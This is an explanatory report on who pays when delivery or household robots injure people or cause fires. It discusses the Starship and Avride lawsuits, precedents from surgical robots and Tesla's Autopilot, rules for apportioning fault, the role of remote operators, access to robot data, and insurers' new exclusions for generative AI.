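No published judgment seems to decide who must pay for an injury or a fire caused by a delivery or household robot. Such a ruling may still exist, because state trial courts publish few rulings and a search for "robot" would miss a suit in which the machine is called a vacuum. The public record consists mainly of a few claims against delivery companies. Decisions about surgical robots and partly automated cars give a better idea of what a court would want proved.

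### A robot in reverse in Arizona

On 22 September 2023 Trudy Perez, aged 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) summarises her complaint against Starship, which alleges that a robot crossed in front of her, then suddenly reversed into her lower leg as she walked behind it and knocked her down. Her lawyers say she fractured her spine and has a lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

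Two campus cameras filmed the collision, so the basic facts can be established without Starship. According to Van Buhler's (2023) police report, which describes the footage, the robot had already backed up once, when a car tried to enter the garage. It set off again, reversed into Perez as she passed behind it, pulled forward a few feet and then reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground. Liz Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026) reports that the robot hit her twice, but the analyst who reviewed the video wrote that it stopped short the second time. Van Buhler saw no car or other obstacle in front of the robot when it struck her.

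Perez claims strict product liability, alleging that the robot's software and sensors were defective. The video partly supports her, since few people would expect a robot with a clear path to back into someone. But it doesn't show why the robot reversed. A failed rear sensor or a planning error would point to a defect, while a person at the controls might not.

Starship could also dispute whether strict product liability applies to it. American courts developed the doctrine for companies that sell or lease products, but Starship keeps its robots and sells deliveries. Perez could answer that a manufacturer running its own machines has more control over their safety than one that sells them. Press accounts of Starship's defence do not mention this objection to strict liability, but it could matter to any delivery company that builds its own fleet.

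Perez's negligence claim doesn't depend on a theory about the software. She alleges that Starship used the campus as a testing ground, failed to operate the robot safely and broke traffic rules by not yielding to a pedestrian. She is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she alleges either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. American plaintiffs may plead contradictory versions of events, and Perez can't know which is true until Starship hands over its records.

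Carey reports that Starship blames her own negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party. In Arizona, a plaintiff's carelessness reduces a negligence award but is generally no defence to strict product liability, so there is good reason to plead both. Doctors will have to assess the pre-existing injuries. Van Buhler noted a fresh four-inch cut, back pain and trouble walking, which shows that the fall hurt her but not that it broke her spine. If she already had a weak back, Starship would still owe her for making it worse, but not for the earlier damage.

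The coverage does not name the third party. A driver entering the garage would be an obvious candidate, because a car seems to have caused the first reversal. But Van Buhler observed that nothing was in front of the robot at the moment of impact, so a car is a weak excuse for the second reversal.

Arizona allows two years to sue over a personal injury, so Perez had until 22 September 2025. Press coverage of her case began only in July 2026 and gives no filing date. She must have filed before that month, because Starship had already set out its defences. She probably sued in time, since the reported defences do not include the time limit, which a defendant has to raise. Confirming this would require the court docket. The coverage mentions no ruling.

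An insurer may also have an interest in the result. Perez was at work, so workers' compensation, which pays for injuries on the job regardless of fault, may have covered her treatment. It normally prevents a worker from suing her employer, but not from suing an outsider such as Starship. In Arizona, the insurer can then recover what it paid from any award. If the worker doesn't sue within a year, the claim passes to the insurer, which can sue or return the claim to her.

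### Two cyclists against Avride

Conor Shannon, a 32-year-old actuary, was cycling home in Jersey City at about 5 p.m. on 22 October 2025 when he collided with an Avride robot in a bike lane. He flew over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). He also lost consciousness, so he can offer little testimony about what the robot did next.

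Sarah Ahern, a passer-by, told News 12 New Jersey that the robot pulled into the street directly in front of the cyclist and then tried to turn and finish its delivery (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'*, 2026). She blocked it with her leg and took photographs before it left.

Despite that headline, Shannon may not have sued yet. His lawyer, Adam Lederman, had not filed a complaint by 15 May 2026, four days after the News 12 story. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported in July that Shannon still planned to sue. No later report of a filing appears to be public, so there are no rulings to discuss. New Jersey allows two years to sue, which gives him until 22 October 2027.

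Lederman intends to sue both Avride and Uber. He accuses Avride of "beta testing in the real world" and expects its internal documents to show that it needs the public to supply data. This argument resembles Perez's complaint about a testing ground and is not very strong on its own, because nearly every robot company improves its software with data from the street, and doing so isn't careless in itself. It would be much stronger if the documents showed that Avride knew its robots had trouble with bike lanes and sent them out anyway.

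Avride has not given its version of the crash. It told reporters that it could not comment on an active legal matter and that its robots follow traffic laws. If the case reaches court, Avride will probably argue that Shannon should have seen the robot and braked. Its marketing could work against it, since its website has said that collisions with people and obstacles are "out of the question". Shannon bought nothing from Avride, so he probably can't sue over a broken promise, but his lawyer could ask an Avride engineer under oath what the claim was based on.

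Lederman also told News 12 that this might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone, but Perez fell two years earlier, and another cyclist had already sued the same company. Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025) reports that a man on an electric bicycle collided with an Avride robot in Austin, Texas, on 10 September 2024. He says the robot failed to yield at an intersection and left him with serious injuries. Avride denied every allegation, said his own negligence contributed and asked for a jury. The outcome does not appear to be public.

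The Austin plaintiff is seeking up to $250,000. Texas asks plaintiffs to choose a bracket, and $250,000 is the top of the lowest one, so the figure is probably not an estimate of his losses.

The Austin cyclist's case may help Shannon more than it helps the cyclist himself. Courts often let a plaintiff use earlier accidents to show that a company knew of a danger, if the accidents were similar enough. In both cases an Avride robot allegedly crossed into a cyclist's path, and the Austin crash came 13 months before the one in Jersey City. KFYO also quotes Avride as saying that its robots must give way to bicycles. In May 2026, an Avride robot reportedly entered a Philadelphia crossing against a stop signal and hit a truck. That incident would help Shannon less because it came after his crash and so can't show what Avride knew beforehand.

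### Fires and the burnt machine

Suits over fires started by household robots are hard to find, partly because insurers have often sued in their customers' names. Fire suits should be easier to win than pavement cases, because a home insurer that has paid for a burnt kitchen has money for experts and a clear sum to recover.

An insurer suing over a fire also needs the remains of the robot vacuum. Fire investigators in the United States commonly follow NFPA 921, a guide under which they form a hypothesis about the cause, test it against the evidence and consider the alternatives. If the owner has thrown the vacuum away, the manufacturer can argue that it lost the chance to show the fire began in the wall socket. A court may then limit the insurer's evidence or even dismiss the claim.

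If a robot vacuum pushed an electric heater against a curtain and started a fire, an engineer who examined the burned vacuum might find nothing wrong with it. The best evidence might be the cleaning map and timestamps on the manufacturer's servers, which could show that the robot was beside the heater a few minutes before the alarm went off.

If the owner or insurer can't reach the manufacturer, they may sue the online marketplace, but American courts disagree about whether it is liable. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for burns from a hoverboard that another company had sold through its site. The same year, in *Amazon v. McMillan*, a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control, and the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller under Texas law because it had never owned the product, even though it had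 stored and shipped it. The owner of a vacuum that caught fire could therefore have a claim against the marketplace in California but not in Texas.

### What proof courts have demanded

Roland Mracek had his prostate removed in Pennsylvania in 2005 with a da Vinci surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. During the operation the robot displayed error messages and stopped working, and the surgeon finished with other instruments. Mracek later suffered bleeding, erectile dysfunction and pain. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a federal court ruled for the manufacturer without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2010.

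Mracek had no expert evidence that the machine was defective. Pennsylvania lets a plaintiff infer a defect from a malfunction, but the plaintiff must offer evidence that rules out misuse and other reasonable causes. The court held that ordinary jurors could not determine without an expert whether such a complex machine was defective. Mracek also had no expert evidence that the failure had caused his injuries, which might have resulted from the surgery even without the failure.

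Perez is in a better position on the second point. She doesn't need an engineer to explain how a robot could knock her over, although a doctor would still have to connect the fall to the fracture. On the first point, she may face the same demand as Mracek if she wants to prove a fault in the software. Because engineers are expensive to hire, many people with smaller injuries will have to rely on simple negligence or give up.

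*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) was about whom a manufacturer must warn. Fred Taylor suffered severe complications after a surgeon in Washington state removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot in 2008. It was the surgeon's first such operation without a supervisor. Intuitive had warned surgeons against operating on obese patients, and Taylor was well over its limit. The jury found for Intuitive, but the state supreme court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

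Intuitive had argued that warning the surgeon was enough. The court disagreed because the hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so the hospital needed to know the risks too. The decision rests on Washington's product liability statute and may not carry over to other states. But the reasoning fits rented humanoids and serving robots well, because a manufacturer may train one employee to operate the robot without telling the shopping centre how far away to keep children.

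The third case shows that a human's obvious fault doesn't always save the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set the losses at $129 million and added $200 million to punish Tesla:

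0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The punitive damages were not reduced for McGee's share, so they make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed. Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). The judge refused in February 2026, leaving Tesla to turn to the federal appeals court.

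The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. A robot company that advertises autonomy and then blames a remote operator for not watching could face a similar argument. However, a jury verdict does not bind other courts, and a death caused by a fast-moving car is likely to lead to a far larger award than a broken collarbone.

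### Dividing the blame

State law decides how much a claimant receives once a jury has assigned shares of fault. Suppose a cyclist loses $100,000 in a collision with a robot. In the first version, the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the cyclist, 65% to the company that builds and runs the robot, and 15% to the platform that took the order. In the second, it assigns 55% to the cyclist.

| State | Cyclist 20% at fault | Cyclist 55% at fault |
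|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Robot company owes $65,000, platform owes $15,000 | The two companies owe $45,000 between them |
| New Jersey | Cyclist can collect the full $80,000 from the robot company | Nothing |
| Texas | Cyclist can collect the full $80,000 from the robot company | Nothing |

New Jersey makes a defendant liable for the whole award once its share reaches 60%, and Texas does so above 50%. That protects the cyclist if the platform can't pay. But the robot company is much more likely to be unable to pay, and then the rule doesn't help, because the platform's 15% share is too small to trigger it. The cyclist would then get $15,000 in any of the three states. A lawyer suing a young robot company therefore has good reason to try to raise the platform's share.

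This is not easy when the platform neither built nor ran the robot. A company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. *Majestic Realty v. Toti Contracting* (1959), a New Jersey case about a botched demolition, sets out the main exceptions. The company can be liable if it kept control over how the contractor did the work, chose an incompetent contractor, or hired it for something inherently dangerous. A robot moving at walking pace is hardly inherently dangerous, so Shannon would do better to ask how Uber checked Avride's safety record, whether it knew about the Austin crash, and whether it could have told Avride to keep off certain streets.

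Uber might also try to keep the dispute out of court. In *McGinty v. Zheng* (2024), a New Jersey appeals court sent the claim of a couple hurt in an Uber ride to private arbitration. Their daughter had accepted Uber's terms on her mother's phone while ordering food. Shannon was riding his own bicycle and says a robot has never delivered to him, so even if he has an Uber account, he could argue that the crash had nothing to do with his use of the service. If a court disagreed and sent his claim to arbitration, the result might never become public.

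A robot can contribute to an accident without touching anyone. In September 2023 a driver at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte hit a student while turning, breaking several bones in her face. He told police that he was distracted by some Starship robots, which he feared would drive into the road, according to 404 Media's *‘Student Should Have a Healthy-Looking BMI’*. A jury would probably put most or all of the blame on him, because drivers are expected to watch the road. But robots that stop and start at a kerb make it harder for drivers to judge a junction, and in a state that divides fault, the driver's insurer has an incentive to argue that the robots contributed.

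### The remote operator as the nearest human

AZ Big Media lists the remote operator and the programmer among those who might be at fault in a robot crash. Claimants seldom want money from either one personally, because they can sue the employer under vicarious liability. For the same reason, Starship would gain little in Perez's case by blaming its own employee, whose share of the fault would count as Starship's. It might gain more by blaming a contractor's employee.

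A worker may also be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had little real control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly with instruments that contradicted each other. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

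In March 2018, about five years before Perez's fall, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

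Elish's idea fits criminal and disciplinary cases better than claims for compensation, where the money nearly always comes from a company or its insurer. It also should not excuse every operator. Vasquez was looking at her phone, and a remote operator who steers a robot into somebody has made an ordinary mistake.

Estonia's rules count the remote operator as the driver, so nobody had to argue about who was driving after the taxi crash in July 2026, although the operator was about 15 kilometres away. But details reported by IntelliNews suggest that the operator's mistake was not the only cause. Other traffic hid the taxi from the vehicle in the bus lane, and the rules also require a safety driver inside every such taxi. Investigators who looked only at the operator's mistake would not examine what the cameras showed, how long the picture took to arrive, or why the person in the car did not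 brake.

Estonian law makes the possessor of a motor vehicle liable for damage caused by its operation, even without fault, and requires motor insurance. The victim of a taxi crash can therefore be compensated while the authorities decide what to do about the operator. The same arrangement could cover delivery robots, but only if an insured company is responsible for each robot.

It is less clear who would count as the driver of a robot that mostly steers itself. A Starship employee told the Charlotte campus in 2023 that a remote team watched crossings at all the company's campuses and took over when an alert showed a robot was stuck. The robot that hit Perez was at the exit of a parking garage, which might or might not count as a crossing. Its software or a person trying to help could have made it change direction repeatedly.

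Avride says its robots need no continuous oversight, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking. If so, perhaps nobody was watching when Shannon was hit. Shannon would then have no operator to blame, but could ask why a company sent a robot across a bike lane at rush hour unwatched.

### Who holds the video

Starship could answer most of the open questions about Perez's accident from its own records. A log of commands would show whether a person or the software put the robot into reverse, and the sensor data would show whether the robot had detected her. The company knew about the accident the same day. According to Van Buhler, a Starship representative said footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock, and asked for Perez's details to offer her insurance information and "promo codes".

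KYMA and Carey both write that Starship gave the police its video. The police report records only that Starship promised the video and that Van Buhler planned to write a supplement when it arrived. The released file doesn't contain that supplement. A journalist, Koebler, later asked the university for any video or audio from the case. His request, in *Starship delivery robot reports*, is marked "No Responsive Documents". That is odd, because the police had saved two clips from their own cameras. The university may have deleted them by then or searched in the wrong place, so an injured person should ask for a copy of any footage early.

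Starship's general policy also gives it a good deal of control. In documents 404 Media obtained from Charlotte, the company asks campus police to notify it after an incident and says its own safety team would "lead" the investigation. It told the university it shares video with police only in limited situations involving crime. Van Buhler classified Perez's accident as "No Crime", so on a strict reading the policy would not have allowed the police to see the robot's video. Starship also refused the university's request for operating data, because the data could reveal how its technology works.

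A lawsuit changes this, since each side must hand over relevant evidence. Companies must also preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a claim, as a company surely does when it offers the injured person its insurance details. But the penalties for losing electronic data are limited. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. If an automatic system overwrote the video after 30 days, the judge can order milder measures to make up for the loss.

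Within minutes of the 2019 Tesla crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that experts working for the plaintiffs recovered evidence of the transfer from the car's computer, and that Tesla then located the file on its servers. The company said it had made an honest mistake. Plaintiffs with less money for experts might have gone to trial without the most important evidence.

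Davis, Saperstein & Salomon (2026), Shannon's law firm, says in a press release that a lawyer must quickly demand that the companies keep all video and stored data. The advice is sound because Shannon can't remember the crash and Ahern's photographs show the robot only afterward, though a law firm has an obvious interest in telling people to hire a lawyer early.

### Would a compulsory recorder help?

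Grieman, in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, describes a proposal to build an "ethical black box" into every robot. The device records everything the robot acts on, such as sounds and images, and what it does in response. Researchers on the RoboTIPS project have tested it on several kinds of robot, in laboratories and in staged accidents, and hope it will become standard.

Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If a delivery robot has six cameras that each produce 4 megabits of video a second, it generates 3 megabytes a second. A 12-hour day comes to about 130 gigabytes, but the minute before and the minute after a collision take up only:

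120 × 3 = 360 megabytes

Deciding what should make the recorder save those two minutes is harder. Recorders in cars usually respond to a sudden change of speed or an airbag deployment, but a heavy robot that brushes against an old woman may barely slow down, and one that blocks a wheelchair ramp doesn't hit anything. A useful rule would also save the recording after an emergency stop, whenever a remote operator takes over, and when a bystander reports an incident using the number on the robot's label.

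Giving injured people access to a robot's data matters even more than requiring the robot to record it. Delivery companies already collect much of this data to run and improve their robots, so a recorder that only they could open would not have helped Perez much. The rules for cars are a poor model for access. The EU requires event recorders in new cars, while the United States sets standards for those that manufacturers choose to fit. A US federal law of 2015 gives the data to the vehicle's owner or lessee, which protects drivers' data from manufacturers. The same rule for delivery robots would give the data to the company that the injured person wants to sue.

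A better rule would require the operator to file a sealed copy of the recording with a city or another neutral body within a day or two of a reported injury, and would give the injured person a right to see it. Courts already use confidentiality orders to handle trade secrets, which companies would object to exposing. Privacy is a stronger objection, since the recording will include passers-by and perhaps the inside of someone's home, and Illinois customers are already suing over what delivery robots' sensors collect. Saving only two minutes of the recording and deleting it once the time for a claim has passed would limit the intrusion. For household robots, the owner should probably decide whether to release images from inside the home.

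Even a complete recording may not explain why a robot acted as it did, and Grieman accepts that somebody still has to interpret the data. Modern robots often use neural networks, whose decisions even their designers struggle to trace. An engineer may have to replay the accident through the same software to learn whether a small change would have prevented it, so the operator would need to keep the version that was running at the time. A remote update may replace that version within days. Keeping full recordings and old software may cost more than it is worth for a cheap vacuum, and a short log of movements, bumps and battery temperature would settle most disputes. Delivery robots and humanoids that perform in public are expensive enough, and close enough to strangers, to justify the full recorder.

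## Does insurance pay when a robot hurts someone?

Ordinary insurance probably covers most of the harm that home and service robots do now, because most policies cover fires and injuries regardless of what kind of machine caused them. That may be changing, because American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding losses caused by generative AI from business policies, and some newer robots run on software that may fit the wording's definition of generative AI.

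### Three losses and the policies that might pay

A home policy normally pays for a kitchen burnt by a robot vacuum, even if the owner was careless, for instance by leaving a heater plugged in. If the home insurer then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, the manufacturer can claim on its product liability insurance, which covers injury and damage that its products cause after sale. That insurance normally excludes the faulty vacuum itself and the cost of a recall, so a manufacturer that has to replace 30,000 machines must pay for them itself unless it has separate recall cover.

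A guest who trips over a robot would claim on the owner's liability cover, which is part of most home policies. It pays if the owner was negligent, for instance by setting the robot to run during a party. Standard American home policies also pay a small amount, often $1,000 to $5,000, towards a guest's medical bills, regardless of who was at fault. Neither part covers people who live in the household, so a family whose humanoid kicked their own child would have to rely on health insurance and a claim against the manufacturer.

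Home insurance policies leave motor accidents to car insurance. The standard American form defines a motor vehicle as a self-propelled land vehicle, which could include a robot mower. The mower should still be covered, because the form makes an exception for unregistered vehicles that service a home. An insurer would have a better argument for denying coverage of a wheeled robot that follows its owner home carrying shopping.

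Owners of humanoid robots in the UK can now buy a policy that avoids such arguments. In October 2026, Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux launched what they call the country's first household policy for humanoids (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*). Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) reports that it covers theft of or damage to the robot, sudden damage to the home, and the owner's liability if the robot injures someone. The liability cover may duplicate what an ordinary home policy offers. The policy has probably paid few claims, if any, since humanoids are not expected in UK homes until 2027.

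A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would normally claim against the operator, whose general liability policy pays the compensation and legal costs. Limits of $1 million per accident and $2 million a year are common. These policies exclude accidents involving an "auto", which the standard form defines mainly as a land vehicle designed for travel on public roads. A delivery robot is designed mainly for pavements, and many state laws say it is not a motor vehicle, so the exclusion probably does not apply. An insurer might still cite the exclusion after a collision in a bike lane. The operator should make sure beforehand that the policy wording settles whether the robot is an "auto", because a car insurer might refuse the same claim.

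The cause of an accident can also decide which policy pays. Yoav Levy, whose company sells monitoring for connected machines, says in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026) that hacking, faulty software and bad configuration can all lead a robot to do the same damage, but different insurers may have to pay. Somebody does have to establish the cause, though Levy has a commercial interest in saying so. Andrew Hill of the broker WTW describes a worse outcome in *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* (Garlick). A property policy might exclude damage from a cyberattack while the cyber policy excludes damage to property. If a hijacked robot wrecked the company's stock, the company could then collect from neither policy.

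### How much cover the law requires

Insurance can pay an injured pedestrian only if the operator has bought it. Florida, Texas and Washington are among the US states that require delivery robot operators to carry at least $100,000 of general liability cover. In Florida, that minimum applies to all of a company's robots combined, not to each robot. State minimums for self-driving cars range from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

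A lower minimum for delivery robots makes some sense, because they usually do much less damage than cars. But a single broken hip could use up the whole $100,000, and losses from an accident like the one in Tallinn could easily exceed it. If nine bus passengers each lost $20,000, their losses would total $180,000. The minimum cover would pay each of them about $11,100, and the operator would have to pay the rest from its own assets.

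Since November 2023, South Korea's amended robot law has allowed outdoor robots that pass a safety certification to use pavements, and has required their operators to insure against injury and property damage. The country generally has no such insurance requirement for household robots, so if a guest trips over one, any insurance payout depends on whether the owner has a home policy.

### What the new exclusions remove

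Verisk, a company whose standard forms many American insurers use, wrote the three generative AI exclusions that became available in January 2026. Each is an endorsement, a page that an insurer can add to an existing policy. The table is based on the descriptions in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big I, an association of American insurance agents. The robot examples are hypothetical.

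| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes | A loss it might affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | An operator's robot knocks down a pedestrian |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | A shop's talking robot falsely calls a customer a thief |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage | A robot injures someone after its manufacturer has sold it |

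All three apply only to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and none attaches to a home policy, so the owner of the burnt kitchen would still be paid. But if her insurer then pursued the manufacturer, it might find that the manufacturer had no cover.

An exclusion does not change who is liable. If the insurer refuses to pay, the operator still owes the pedestrian the money. A large company can pay it from its own funds, but a young company with few assets besides its robots may not be able to, leaving the pedestrian to bear the loss.

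Many liability policies cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, no matter when the manufacturer sold the product. If a robot sold in 2024 injures someone in 2029, the manufacturer's 2029 policy applies, including any exclusions the insurer has added by then.

### Testing the definition on three robots

Verisk's definition of generative AI has two parts: the software must have learned from data, and it must be able to produce "content or responses". The definition gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is open-ended.

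A simple robot vacuum that turns whenever its bumper touches something does not meet this definition, because an engineer wrote its rules and it has not been trained on anything.

Many delivery robots are harder to classify because they combine fixed rules with trained software. A trained detector might label a shape in the camera image as a pedestrian, and a rule then tells the robot to stop. The detector meets the first half of the definition, but it is debatable whether the label is a "response". A literal reading would cover almost every trained system, since they all respond to an input, and would make the word "generative" redundant. Big I instead distinguishes regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates new content. American courts usually read exclusions narrowly, resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour and make the insurer prove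 that an exclusion applies, so the operator of this robot should probably win a coverage dispute.

Some newer robots, including humanoids, run on a language-and-vision model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" into a series of movements, often by predicting one step after another as a chatbot predicts words. Some also write out a plan in text before they move. A written plan is "content" in the ordinary sense, and a movement in answer to an instruction can easily be called a "response". If such a robot misunderstood the instruction and swept a pan of hot soup onto a guest, the insurer would have a strong case for refusing to pay.

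The insurer would still have to connect the model to the injury. If the humanoid fell on the guest because a knee joint snapped, the model did not cause the fall. But many courts read "arising out of" broadly, and an insurer could argue that the robot would not have been walking there without the model.

If a manufacturer remotely replaces a fleet's rule-based navigation with a language-and-vision model in the middle of the year, an operator with CG 40 47 in its policy could immediately lose cover, even though the policy itself has not changed.

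W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has much broader wording that excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI. This would exclude claims involving the delivery robot's trained detector, and perhaps claims involving a simple robot that a claimant wrongly described as AI. But Berkley introduced the wording for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). These policies would not normally pay a pedestrian with a broken wrist, so the wording matters to robot accidents mainly because other insurers could copy it into general liability policies.

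In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Gregory Allen warns that under Berkley's wording a claimant's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI. The risk is real, but a lawyer who wants her client to be paid has every reason to write that the robot was badly designed and leave out what kind of software it ran. The law firm Fenwick similarly argues in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that cover often depends on how a claimant frames the claim rather than on the technology.

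No court appears to have ruled on Verisk's or Berkley's wording by early December 2026. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there was no leading case yet. A court might also have to decide whether an operator whose policy has an AI exclusion still meets a state's $100,000 insurance requirement. Courts have often refused to enforce exclusions that undercut compulsory car insurance, and an injured pedestrian could ask a court to reject an AI exclusion on the same grounds.

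### Permission to exclude is not exclusion

In most states, an insurer must file its wording for ordinary business policies with the insurance commissioner or get it approved before using it. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS, which cites the figure, adds that more than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026.

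These numbers do not show how many businesses have lost cover. An approval allows an insurer to add the exclusion but does not require it to. AIG filed an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Hill, who works in London, said AI exclusions were still "relatively uncommon". A founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, made the boldest forecast in Big I's article, that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

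The 80% figure also counts requests, not policies. An insurance group with ten subsidiaries that each filed in 50 states would account for 500 requests. The figure leaves out surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks and can generally use wording that no commissioner has approved. A young robot company is a typical customer for them. According to Big I, some surplus lines insurers already exclude AI, so robot operators may be losing cover faster than the approvals suggest.

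McMullin expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions rapidly in most types of policy. But she also thinks some will hesitate because a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell, and that others will cover AI for an extra premium.

### Policies written for robots

A few insurers already cover injuries caused by robots. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* describes a programme from Axis for companies that make or deploy autonomous robots. The programme covers injury and property damage when a robot's navigation or perception fails, physical damage after hackers take control, and lost production when an update or sensor failure puts a robot out of action. It also helps a company that faces a claim because of a supplier's faulty part. This would be useful to a delivery robot maker that buys its cameras from another company, because an injured pedestrian would sue the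 robot maker.

Relm, a Bermuda insurer, offers PONTAAI, one of three AI products announced in Relm Insurance (2025). According to *Relm's PONTAAI Solution*, the policy sits above a company's other policies and can pay where they exclude AI or fall short. It covers injury and property damage caused by an AI system's failure, according to the same document. An operator whose general liability insurer had added CG 40 47 might buy it to cover what that endorsement excludes. Relm's examples are a diagnostic tool and a logistics planner, so a robot operator should ask for written confirmation that a collision is covered. Neither Axis nor Relm appears to publish its limits or prices.

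Chinese insurers have moved faster. China Pacific Insurance (CPIC) sells cover for commercial humanoids by the day, week or month (*CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications*, (Re)in Asia, 2025). It covers damage to the robot and injury or damage to others. Daily cover suits the rental firms whose humanoids perform at shopping centres, though it also lets a careless firm insure only the shows it considers risky. *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025) reports that Ping An's product covers research, production and operation, and that PICC's includes injuries caused by delivery robots. Zhang (2025) reports that insurers in China have also extended cover to cyberattacks and algorithmic faults.

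The most detailed public price is for a PICC policy on two 60-kilogram humanoids in Hubei province. EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* gives the premium as about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot per year, with maximum compensation of 500,000 yuan. The policy covers both damage to the robots and injuries to other people. One repair can cost from 30,000 to 300,000 yuan, so even if PICC had no other costs, it would need six to 60 years of premiums from a robot to pay for one repair. The maximum compensation also looks low, because the family of the girl kicked in Xiangyang first put their costs at more than 420,000 yuan.

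PYMNTS reports that Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to start selling robot insurance in Japan in November 2026, at about 20% above the price of conventional industrial cover. The policy covers injury claims and the wages of people who fill in for a broken robot. Judging by the markup, the insurer seems to have started from the price of a familiar product and added a margin for uncertainty.

Zurich and the insurance technology firm YAS launched robot cover for businesses in Hong Kong in June 2026. Zurich (2026) describes it as part of a series of "micro-insurance" products for different uses. Published accounts differ on what it covers. Lisay (2026), in *Zurich, YAS launch embedded robotics insurance in Hong Kong*, mentions repair costs and the deductibles on related policies, while a release from YAS adds liability to third parties. The liability cover matters most to a shopper hit by a patrol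 robot. Neither account gives limits or prices.

YAS has also built a second layer for 100 security robots run by Axonex. YAS's *Axonex security-robot fleet* calls this layer "a protection pool, not a policy" and lists eight kinds of loss that it says Zurich's cover leaves out. One is harm from a robot's own navigation decisions when its sensors are working. If that is accurate, the standard cover would omit one of the most likely ways for a patrol robot to hurt a shopper. But YAS sells the extra layer, so it benefits from making the gap look wide. An operator should also check what rights it has against the pool if the reserve runs out, since the usual protections for policyholders may not apply.

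None of these insurers seems to have published details of a claim paid to an injured bystander, so we know from the policy wording what they have promised, but not how readily they pay.

### Working out a premium

An insurer that had good data could price a delivery robot quite easily. The figures here are invented. Suppose that each robot has a 1 in 200 chance per year of causing an injury claim, that the average claim costs $40,000, and that the insurer needs 35% of the premium for its expenses and profit:

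Premium = (frequency × average claim) / (1 − 0.35) = (0.005 × $40,000) / 0.65 ≈ $308

The insurer has to estimate how often claims will occur, and operators publish too little about injuries and use for an outsider to do that well. One claim in 200 robot-years gives the same observed rate as 50 claims in 10,000 robot-years, but it is much weaker evidence. The table shows the premium the insurer would need if the true frequency were at the upper 95% bound, calculated with the Poisson method applied earlier to Starship's road crossings.

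| Experience | Claims | Premium at observed rate | Premium at upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 robot-years | 1 | $308 | $1,460 |
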